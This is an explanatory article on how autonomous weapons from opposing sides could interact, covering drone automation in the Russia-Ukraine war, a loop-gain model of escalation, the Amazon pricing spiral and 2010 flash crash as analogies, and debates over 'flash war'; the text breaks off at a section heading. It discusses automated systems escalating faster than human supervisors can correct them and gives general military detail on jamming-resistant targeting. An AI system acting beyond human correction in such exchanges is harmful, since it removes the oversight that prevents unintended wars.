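# When opposing AI weapon systems engage each other: escalation, unpredictability and spillover

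## What the weapons are and how two of them come to fight

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia and Ukraine have both tried out weapons that fit this description or come close to it, and the United States and China are investing heavily in the technology. If two opponents both have such weapons, they will sooner or later meet. Each machine then responds to the other, and these exchanges can happen faster than people can judge them or step in. Military analysts worry that a local clash could grow in this way into a conflict that neither government chose. The extreme case, so far hypothetical, is usually called a flash war. Analysts also worry about effects far from the fighting, on computer networks, trade and diplomacy.

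Much of the practical experience comes from the war in Ukraine, where drones attack other drones every day. In March 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, an analysis by the Ukrainian military expert Dmytro Zhmailo. People generally still choose the targets in these fights, but the other steps are increasingly automated.

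### One interception, step by step

A Shahed is a one-way attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia now builds and calls the Geran. In the basic version, a crew enters the target's coordinates before launch and the drone flies there without a pilot. One of Ukraine's defences is the interceptor drone, a small aircraft that costs roughly $1,000 to $2,000 and chases the Shahed down. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Next-generation interceptors* that a company in Brave1, the country's defence-technology cluster, has automated most of the chase and tested the system in combat in the Kharkiv region.

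An engagement cycle is one round of detecting, identifying, deciding, acting and observing the result. In the Kharkiv system, people and machines divide the cycle like this:

| Step | What happens | Person or machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Sensors pick up the Shahed and software follows its track | Machine, while an operator watches the tracks in real time |
| Deciding | The operator selects one track and orders the attack | Person |
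| Acting | The interceptor calculates a course and flies to the Shahed | Machine |
| Identifying | On-board software recognises an enemy drone and locks on | Machine |
| Acting | The interceptor closes in and destroys the Shahed | Machine |
| Observing | Someone or something confirms the hit | The ministry does not specify |

In the textbook cycle, identification comes before the decision, but here the machine makes its own identification afterward. The operator must already have some reason to treat a track as hostile before approving an attack on it, but software must then establish at close range that the object is a Shahed.

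The ministry says the technology automates 95% of the cycle from launch to destruction, but it does not explain what it counted to get that figure. The figure is a poor guide to who is in control, because the remaining 5% includes both the choice of target and the order to attack.

The Russian crew made its decision earlier, when it entered the coordinates. A basic Shahed flies its programmed route whether or not an interceptor is behind it. Both weapons are uncrewed, but only the interceptor responds to the other, so the engagement ends after a single cycle. A chain of response and counter-response requires an attacking weapon that also reacts to the defender, and some Russian drones have begun to do so.

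### Terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the same directive. It found in early 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of its own. Ukrainian sources often called any uncrewed vehicle "autonomous", even one with only automatic navigation. Headlines about drones that "autonomously" shoot down Shaheds may use the word just as loosely.

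A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, as with the Kharkiv interceptor. It has a human on the loop if it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The interceptor would move into this second category if it attacked every hostile track without asking and the operator could only stop it. A drone that flies without a radio link fits neither category, because people set its limits before launch and cannot approve or stop its attacks afterward.

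The two governments give humans different roles. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame wrote in Salon in September 2026. Russian officials also speak of "human control", but they mean the ability to alter a system, switch it off or limit the types of target it may attack, and do not insist that a person verify each target. The Ukrainian rule seems slightly at odds with the Kharkiv interceptor, whose software makes the final identification. The two are compatible if the operator watches the approach and can call it off, but the ministry neither confirms nor rules this out.

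Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict, or its spread to new places, parties or kinds of target. Governments often escalate on purpose, but two unintended kinds of escalation matter more here. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) calls escalation accidental when it follows from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction, and inadvertent when it follows from an intended act that the opponent takes more seriously than expected.

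Sacks, a US Marine Corps reserve officer, describes a scenario that helps distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. A country blockades a stretch of sea with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If a software fault makes one of them fire on a ship far outside the limit and the other side fires back, the escalation is accidental. It is inadvertent if the weapons work as programmed and sink a ship that crossed the line, and the ship's government, which never understood the warning, treats the sinking as the start of a war. Autonomous weapons blur the distinction, because a commander may intend to switch the weapon on without intending, or even knowing about, a particular shot. The opponent has little way of telling from a sunken ship whether the weapon malfunctioned or worked as programmed.

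A domain is a sphere in which effects occur: land, sea, air, space, computer networks, the economy or diplomacy. Spillover is an effect outside the domain or parties an action was aimed at, as when an attack drone strays into a Baltic state.

### Four kinds of encounter

**Weapon against weapon** fighting, as in the Kharkiv example, is spreading to other machines. Ukraine's 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). The attackers are also starting to respond. Ukrainian military intelligence has found parts of a passive radar seeker, which homes in on the signals a radar gives off, that Russia now fits to some Geran-2 drones, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. An air-defence radar that switches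 on to find such a drone therefore also gives the drone a target, and each machine is then reacting to the other.

Claims about such fights deserve some suspicion. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero says its Lancet attack drone has engaged fast-moving targets, including Ukraine's Magura V7 uncrewed boats, which reportedly carry anti-aircraft missiles. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet's flight path looked like a human pilot's (*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*).

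**Weapon against jammer** contests are less visible but probably have more influence on how the weapons develop. Jamming means drowning out a radio or satellite signal so that a receiver cannot use it. Electronic warfare, which is mainly jamming, causes most of Ukraine's interceptor losses, according to Defence24. Designers on both sides have responded by giving drones on-board software that lets them carry on after the link fails. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its operator and still struck what was probably a Russian tank, because the operator had already selected the target and the software could steer the last stretch. CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

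A person can approve a drone's attack only over a working link. Jamming an opponent's drones therefore pushes that opponent towards drones that need no approval, whatever either side's policy on human control. Defenders have also begun trying to confuse the drones' image recognition. In the city of Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks for this purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

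**Software attacker against software defender** is the equivalent inside computer networks. One program looks for flaws in an opponent's systems and exploits them, while another detects the intrusion and blocks it, cuts off the affected machines or repairs the flaw. Because no physical weapon has to reach a target, a full cycle of attack and response can take a fraction of a second.

**Planning system against planning system** involves no weapon directly. Ukraine's Delta is cloud software that combines reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts into one picture of the battlefield. An AI tool called Avengers finds targets in the video, and a linked module passes them to strike units. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia trying to catch up in mid-2025 with a draft concept for a "Digital Sky of Russia", which would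 combine satellite and drone data in a system operated jointly by people and AI. If both sides have such systems, a person may still approve every attack, but software will have selected what that person looked at, and much of the data it used will be the results of the other side's software.

### What is in use in late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones on the battlefield at scale. But NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were flying one AI-powered model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. With most AI-equipped drones, a person picks the target and software handles the final approach. Weapons that pick their own targets are much rarer, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

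#### What ministries and manufacturers claim

The 95% figure for the interceptor comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, who announced it on Telegram, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. Defence24 dates the capability to early June 2026 and also reports that the operator gives the final authorisation. Nobody has published an independent technical evaluation, and TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* points out that little is known about kill rates beyond official statements. The ministry says it is scaling the system up but gives no numbers, so it is unclear how many of the interceptions in the monthly totals involve it.

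Russia's newer jet-powered drones, which fly at more than 400 km/h, give Ukraine an obvious reason to automate the remaining 5% of the work that operators still do. The jets can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups (crews who shoot at drones from the ground) from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Around August, interceptor drones were stopping only about a tenth of the jets that Russia launched, according to Defence24's figures. Air defence as a whole does better. In the week of 22–28 November, Ukraine's forces destroyed 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones, or 77%, against 91% of the slower types, according to General Staff figures relayed in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The other 255 jets got past the guns, missiles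 and interceptors. In October, about a third of the jets had evaded interception.

A stronger claim concerns a test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications, searched an area with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers, with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from one man, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". It became public only on 10 June 2026. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

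The evidence is not strong enough to treat the test as settled fact, as some commentators do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, says at least two people died and uses the test as part of a case for a treaty, written just before states met in Geneva to discuss one. But Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that sells such drones, and McAuliffe notes in Salon that reports of pre-programming raise doubts about whether the drones selected the targets themselves. If people had marked out a small field that they knew held only Russian soldiers, the software may have had little left to select.

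Fedorov has made a similar claim about occupied Crimea, where he says Ukraine tested a drone that chooses targets without a radio link. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. He added that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone, and there are no reports of deaths.

#### What investigators found in wreckage

The evidence on the Russian side is better because Ukrainians have been able to take apart downed drones. The V2U is a small attack drone that Russia has used in combat since February 2025. On 9 June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said its key feature was the ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). An operator could also take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence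 reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*.

That option seems to have disappeared within months. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile network. According to CSIS, which drew on Ukrainian technical analysis, those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. This shows that nobody was steering them, but not that they selected their own targets, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The evidence for target selection is that they carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and, reportedly, a trained version of YOLOv5, a program that finds objects in images. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and that level of confidence seems about right.

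In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones deciding as a group, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have been involved. CSIS also describes groups that scatter when air defences hit one drone and then re-form. It infers that the drones may recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. If the account of the scattering is right, the V2U adjusts to what the defender does, which a basic Shahed does not.

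The best-documented case involves a different drone, the cheap, mass-produced Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one flying towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) drew on the forensic team, Ukrainian officers and drone experts. The drones in the attack had no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so specialists could examine the stored terrain images and the code listing the objects the drone was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed which model of computer they were. Meduza (2026), in *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone*, observed that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

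The hardware has been independently confirmed, but the reading of the code still depends on Ukrainian officials. Even on their account, people chose the petrol station and software chose only the exact point to hit once the drone was close. Whether that counts as selecting a target depends on how much of the selecting a person may do beforehand, which the definition in the US directive does not settle.

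### Has any exchange taken place without human decisions?

No public account documents a fight in which both sides' weapons operated without human decisions once it had begun. The reports from Bakhmut, Crimea and Zaporizhzhia all describe one side's drones attacking people, vehicles or buildings. In the reported interceptions of Shaheds, an operator on the Ukrainian side ordered the attack. People who want such fights also describe them as still to come. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reported that Fedorov, in an interview published in July 2026 shortly after his dismissal, predicted that the war would eventually reach a stage where "AI-based autonomous drones fight other autonomous drones".

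If a V2U without a modem met a Kharkiv-type interceptor, the only human decision during the engagement would be made by the interceptor's operator, who would choose a track and order the attack. Removing that decision would require new rules and perhaps new software, but no new aircraft.

An exchange of this kind could also already have happened without anyone knowing, even inside the two armies. Small Wars Journal notes that drones flying without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and when two of them destroy each other, the evidence is mixed debris. The lack of a documented case is therefore good evidence that such exchanges are not yet routine, but much weaker evidence that none has happened.

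## How two automatic responses can drive each other upward

No one has documented a fight between weapons that both ran without human decisions, so the case for worrying about one begins with arithmetic. Suppose side A programs its weapons to answer each attack with *a* times the force B last used, and B programs its weapons to answer with *b* times the force A last used. "Force" could be the number of drones a side launches. After each side responds once, the level of force has changed by a factor of *a* × *b*, which is the loop gain. The exchange grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

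If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1.1, each side hits back a little harder than its opponent did, and the loop gain is 1.32. Force reaches 85 times its starting level after 16 cycles and passes 100 times that level in the 17th. Seventeen cycles take 34 seconds if each lasts two seconds, and 17 hours if each lasts an hour.

Now lower *b* to 0.8. The loop gain falls to 0.96 and the exchange dies away, though slowly: after 17 cycles it still has half its original force. A's rule has not changed, and A still answers every attack with 20% more than it received. Whether the exchange grows depends on B's multiplier, which A does not control and probably does not know. (With *a* at 1.2, the dividing line is a *b* of about 0.83.)

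The idea that rivals' responses feed each other is much older than AI. The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites work on military conflict that Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1960. According to the survey, flash crashes differ from these older feedback loops in their speed.

### How far it gets before a person steps in

Speed matters because people need time to react. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a human operator can correct it. That potential depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes.

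With a human in the loop, the person's thinking time is part of every cycle, so the exchange cannot outrun that person. With a human on the loop, the cycles continue while the supervisor notices the problem, works out what is wrong and gets an order through. Here is how much force would grow in the meantime, with the loop gain of 1.32:

| Length of one cycle | Person steps in after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
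|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 times | About 4,100 times | More than any real stock of weapons |
| 1 minute | No full cycle yet | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 hour | No full cycle yet | No full cycle yet | No full cycle yet |

A supervisor who needs a minute is perfectly adequate for the hourly exchange and useless for the two-second one.

Real forces run out of ammunition long before an exchange can grow 4,100-fold. Suppose each side has 500 drones and B opens by launching one. The model allows fractions of a drone, but this makes little difference here. With two-second cycles, A launches its last drone in its 18th response, after about 36 seconds, while B still has around 40 left. A uses more than half its stock in its last three responses. If both sides had 1,000 drones, A would last only about six seconds longer. Limited stocks therefore cap the total damage, but they give a supervisor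 hardly any more time, and most of the damage comes at the very end.

### Where multipliers above 1 could come from

Ordinary military aims can have the same effect as a rule to "answer with 20% more", which designers are unlikely to write into a weapon. An attacker that expects to lose most of its drones sends more. A defender that expects interceptors to miss sends several after each drone, so the attacker has to send even more.

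*Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes another way escalation can happen. For a system whose goal is to win the current battle, escalating may be the best next move whatever the opponent does. The essay compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If both sides' systems work this way, each response makes sense within the current battle, but the result is a larger war that serves neither side.

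None of the weapons described in the previous section escalates this way on its own, because none of them launches reinforcements. In Ukraine, people still decide how many drones to send, so each increase happens at the speed of human planning. The loop in the model could run without people only if software also controlled how many weapons each side commits. In a real system, the multiplier might not be fixed, since software that learns could change its response partway through the exchange.

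### Two booksellers on Amazon

In 2011, two online booksellers accidentally set up almost exactly this model, with prices in place of force. A researcher in the Berkeley laboratory of the biologist Michael Eisen was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen describes how he watched the page and worked out what the sellers' software was doing.

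Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose by roughly 27% a day.

Profnath's multiplier was below 1, presumably because it had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not have the book and would have had to buy a copy if anyone placed an order. The 27% markup would have covered the cost. Both rules made some commercial sense, but neither seller had included a check for absurd prices.

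The model fits the recorded prices closely. On the second day that Eisen's lab followed the listing, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Multiplying that by the loop gain eight times gives the eventual peak of $23,698,655.93 to within $50. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. Eisen says only that somebody noticed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing, which is consistent with its price having fallen first.

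Each cycle of this loop lasted a day, and either seller could have stopped it by entering a new price. The price rose past $20 million because nobody was watching. A slow loop gives people time to intervene only if someone is monitoring it, and a military that has automated a task to free up staff may have no one doing so.

The case shows that two simple, harmless-looking rules can produce runaway growth. It is weaker evidence about how far weapons would escalate, because raising a price cost the sellers nothing and they had no stock to use up.

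### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A much faster case, with thousands of participants, began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract then represented about $50,000 worth of shares. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In New York time, it went like this:

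| Time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy fall below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
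| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

The fund's selling program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold more.

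The official report called the rapid passing of contracts a "hot potato" effect. According to an extract in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Almost all of that volume was the same contracts changing hands, yet the 9% rule would have called for selling roughly another 2,400 because of it.

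An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The E-mini had lost 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23.

The pause did not protect the rest of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors and their software made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Many of these trades came after the E-mini had begun to recover, because falling prices had set off standing orders to sell. Exchanges cancelled the clearly mistaken trades, but a military cannot undo a missile strike.

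#### Did the fast traders cause it?

The best evidence is that high-frequency traders made the Flash Crash worse but did not start it. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts among the 15,422 that traded that day. Together, these 16 accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, a small number compared with a sale of 75,000. While prices were falling, the high-frequency traders managed their holdings much as they had on the earlier days.

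But they normally traded in the direction the price was already moving, and they took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could reach them. This speeds up small price changes by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that it accelerated the fall on 6 May.

Not everyone accepts this division of blame. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay says the official investigation found high-frequency algorithms to be the "primary drivers", though the official narrative begins with the mutual fund's sale. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. A CFTC official said his conduct was significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. However, his program was reportedly off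 during the steepest part of the fall, so his conduct can hardly explain the whole crash.

For weapons, the amplification matters more than the trigger. The crash suggests that a person could give an order that is large but not outrageous, and automatic systems on several sides, all working normally, could turn it into something much bigger. That seems at least as likely as a war in which machines fire first.

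### Scharre's flash war argument

Scharre asked whether something similar could happen between armed forces, and called it a flash war. His argument, in his 2018 book *Army of None*, starts with how closely rival militaries often operate in peacetime. For example, American forces have jockeyed for position with Russian aircraft over the Black Sea and with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. A small incident in such places can set off a crisis, and uncrewed vehicles have already made the rules for handling incidents less forgiving.

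One of his examples comes close to the two-rule model. In 2013, China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent up a fighter to intercept it, and the drone eventually left. Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its territory, a harsher rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war and strike back. Each government had announced a response stronger than the act that would provoke it. People would have carried out both responses and could have changed their minds first, which nobody could have done if software had carried them out.

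Heather Roff, a researcher whom Scharre interviewed, was fairly relaxed about isolated autonomous weapons but worried about networks of them. A single robot firing at the wrong moment would be only an incident, but she thought connections between systems could turn it into a war. If India and Pakistan both patrolled their border with autonomous systems that could escalate in self-defence and call on others, one exchange of fire could draw in weapons along the whole border. The Ukrainian case lacks this connection, because weapons there do not yet call on other weapons by themselves.

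Competition makes the problem harder to avoid. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre recalled Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asking what the United States should do if its rivals' machines make worse decisions than people but make them faster. If speed wins battles, each side has a reason to remove people from the decision cycle, even if both would prefer to keep them there. High-frequency trading developed in a similar way, but financial firms had an exchange that could stop them all at once, and armies have no equivalent.

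### How well the comparison holds up

The comparison with stock markets is useful for showing how a loop can form, but it is a poor guide to how fast a war would grow. Bradford Tousley, then an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, liked the comparison but told Scharre that he was not worried about a flash war. He pointed out that even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, while share prices can move in milliseconds. He made an exception for electronic warfare and computer networks.

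The length of a cycle is the time both sides take to decide plus the time both weapons take to arrive. Automation shortens only the deciding. Suppose two countries exchange missiles with a flight time of 20 minutes, and each government takes ten minutes to decide on a response. A cycle then lasts an hour. If both sides automate the decision completely, it still lasts 40 minutes, and the 17 cycles of the worked example would take more than 11 hours. Leaders would have time to call each other, although they might not use that time well.

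Scharre largely accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles would probably take several hours and that even a lightning invasion would take days. The dividing line runs roughly as follows, although the third row is partly a judgement from the distances involved:

| Kind of combat | What mostly sets the pace | Likely timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming and counter-jamming | Decision speed | Milliseconds upward |
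| Attack and defence in computer networks | Decision speed | Seconds to minutes |
| Drones and missile defence at close range | Both | Seconds to minutes |
| Long-range missile exchange | Weapon speed | Hours |
| Ground invasion | Movement of troops and supplies | Days to weeks |

At close range, weapons have only a short distance to cover, so a person's reaction time can be the longest part of the cycle of attack and response. For this reason, US Navy ships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s. Russia's jet-powered drones also leave Ukrainian gun crews little time to react. Lasers would almost eliminate travel time. But all of these weapons have limited range, so a fight between them could become very intense within a minute and still be confined to a few kilometres.

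A fight can spread only if weapons travel to new places, which takes time. This suggests a less dramatic but more plausible version of the flash war, in which machines fight a very fast local battle that is over, or has used up their ammunition, before either government understands what happened. The governments then have hours to decide how to respond. The first stage would be too fast for people to control, but a larger war would still require decisions that people had time to make.

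In slower kinds of combat, though, the time needed to prepare a strike can limit the pace more than weapon speed does. According to Scharre, the US Army still needs hours to turn a satellite image of a target into an artillery strike and wants to reduce this to minutes. If each side needs three hours to find its next target and the shells land almost at once, 17 cycles take about four days. If software cuts the three hours to five minutes, the 17 cycles take less than three hours. Armies with slow staff work therefore have the most speed to gain from automation, until the flight time of the weapons becomes the limit.

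Physical combat also has limits on escalation that a market lacks. Each launch uses up a drone, and a successful strike may destroy the launcher that would have fired back. Both can lower an opponent's multiplier during an exchange. But a side that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them all immediately, which can make the opening worse. Scharre expects a war between major powers to begin with very large salvos at runways, fuel depots and aircraft. Such an exchange starts near its maximum intensity, so the steady growth in the worked example describes it poorly.

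A deeper weakness of the model is that nobody has measured a "level of force" in combat, let alone the *a* and *b* of an actual pair of weapons. It is not obvious how to do so, or even whether one strike on an air base counts as more or less force than 50 strikes on trenches. By contrast, the price of a book is a single number, and Eisen could read off both sellers' multipliers to several digits. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay suggests combining the increase in combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons into an "escalation metric", but someone would still have to develop it. The figures of 1.2 and 1.1 are therefore only illustrative. They show what would happen if responses fed each other at that rate, and provide no evidence that any real weapons would.

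### The case against expecting a flash war

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody has tested them. It also argues that better information can calm a crisis, because leaders who can see what the other side is doing have less reason to assume the worst.

The researchers ran their own test in early 2023. Twenty-nine people, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, played the government of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with a rival. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival used. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated steadily from pressure on a small ally to conventional strikes on the players' own country.

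The two groups chose similar responses in the opening round, with no statistically significant difference. More than 60% of the players in each group mixed military steps with diplomatic, economic or information measures. Their discussions focused on how to get clear messages to the rival's human leaders. CSIS concluded that AI is not escalatory in itself and that senior leaders are unlikely to hand every crisis decision to an algorithm.

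The result is some evidence about governments but very little about weapons. A study of 29 people could easily miss a moderate difference between two groups. More importantly, the players made every decision at human speed, and the rival's moves were fixed in advance, so there was no feedback loop between the two sides. CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war because wars are rare. That may be true of a warning system, but it doesn't apply to a drone instructed to fire at whatever attacks it. CSIS itself says that the probability of a flash war is not zero.

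AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate important decisions to people or machines. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. This is a good reason to doubt that two automated forces would escalate to nuclear war by themselves. That doubt does not weaken Scharre's argument, because he assumes that people would keep control of nuclear weapons and worries about what happens below that level.

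Past incidents give the sceptics better support. *Army of None* lists several cases in which one country shot down another's drone: Pakistan said it had downed an Indian one over Kashmir, Syria shot down an American one in 2015, and Turkey shot down one that was probably Russian a few months later. None led to a larger conflict. In the model's terms, the loop gain was well below 1. Scharre thinks this may be because the drones were clearly in someone else's airspace, so shooting them down seemed reasonable, and he doubts that the same restraint would hold over disputed territory such as the Senkakus. People also decided how to respond afterwards, so these cases are weak evidence of what two automated systems would have done.

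Scharre told 80,000 Hours that isolated use of autonomous weapons was likely within five to ten years, and that combat too fast for people to manage on a large scale might be 30 or 40 years away. The V2U suggests that isolated use has already begun. Combat at that speed depends on militaries changing how they buy equipment and how they fight, which they tend to do slowly in peacetime and much faster when they are losing. Scharre expects it to happen on computer networks well before the battlefield, because attackers and defenders on networks will have to hand control to machines much sooner.

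## Why the outcome is hard to predict

Scharre describes control over an autonomous system as knowing how it will behave, including where it will fail, and being able to correct it when it goes wrong. In an exchange with two-second cycles, people have no time to correct a weapon, so they control it only as far as they can predict its behavior.

The outcome is hard to predict for four reasons. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two weapons together. A weapon trained on data will meet situations that the data did not cover, and the opponent will create some of them on purpose. Two systems that adapt to each other can behave chaotically even if neither side hides anything. Complicated machinery with little slack breaks down through combinations of faults that its designers never considered. The evidence ranges from mathematical proof to accident investigation, and very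 little of it comes from weapons.

### Nobody can test the pair

An army can test its interceptor against target drones or its best imitation of the enemy's drones, but not against the software the enemy will be running next month. Rivals are unlikely to show each other their algorithms, as Scharre points out. An opponent who can predict how a weapon reacts can exploit the reaction without breaking into the weapon, which he calls behavioural hacking. Secrecy protects against this, but it also prevents the only test that would show how the two weapons behave together.

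Testing two systems separately can completely miss a problem that arises when they interact, as it would have with the two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules. An experiment with a humanoid robot suggests that something similar can happen in machines. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents wrote programs to attack the robot, mostly by feeding it false sensor readings or commands, and other agents wrote programs to defend it. The robot completed its mission in all eight runs with only a defence and in 10 of the 40 runs with only an attack. In the 30 runs that combined one of those ten failed attacks with a defence, the robot reached its goal only 14 times, far fewer than someone would have expected after testing the attack and defence separately. Chance may explain part of the gap, since a walking robot can fall in one run and stay up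 in the next.

Developers rarely test their AI systems together, even where secrecy is not an obstacle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found in 2025 that developers build and test systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact, and warned that errors tolerable in one system could compound across several. It recommends more open-ended simulations and studies of how well the simulations match real use. Studying that match for two rivals' weapons would require data from actual fights between them.

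Capturing enemy weapons can partly help armies predict the outcome. An army with a working copy of the software from a drone like the Molniya could test its own weapons against it, but the copy goes out of date. The V2U drone's design lost its modem within a few months, and software can change much faster than hardware. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. If each side fields five types of weapon, each in three software versions, there are 225 pairs.

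A military can model how its AI systems would interact with an opponent's by guessing about the other side, and the model may be right, but the military cannot check it before relying on it. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, slightly overstated the problem when he argued in 2018 that such interactions would be "impossible to model". In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), he wanted rival militaries to discuss possible feedback loops while they were still designing their systems, which would require each of them to give up some of the secrecy that protects its weapons.

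### Unfamiliar inputs, and inputs chosen by an enemy

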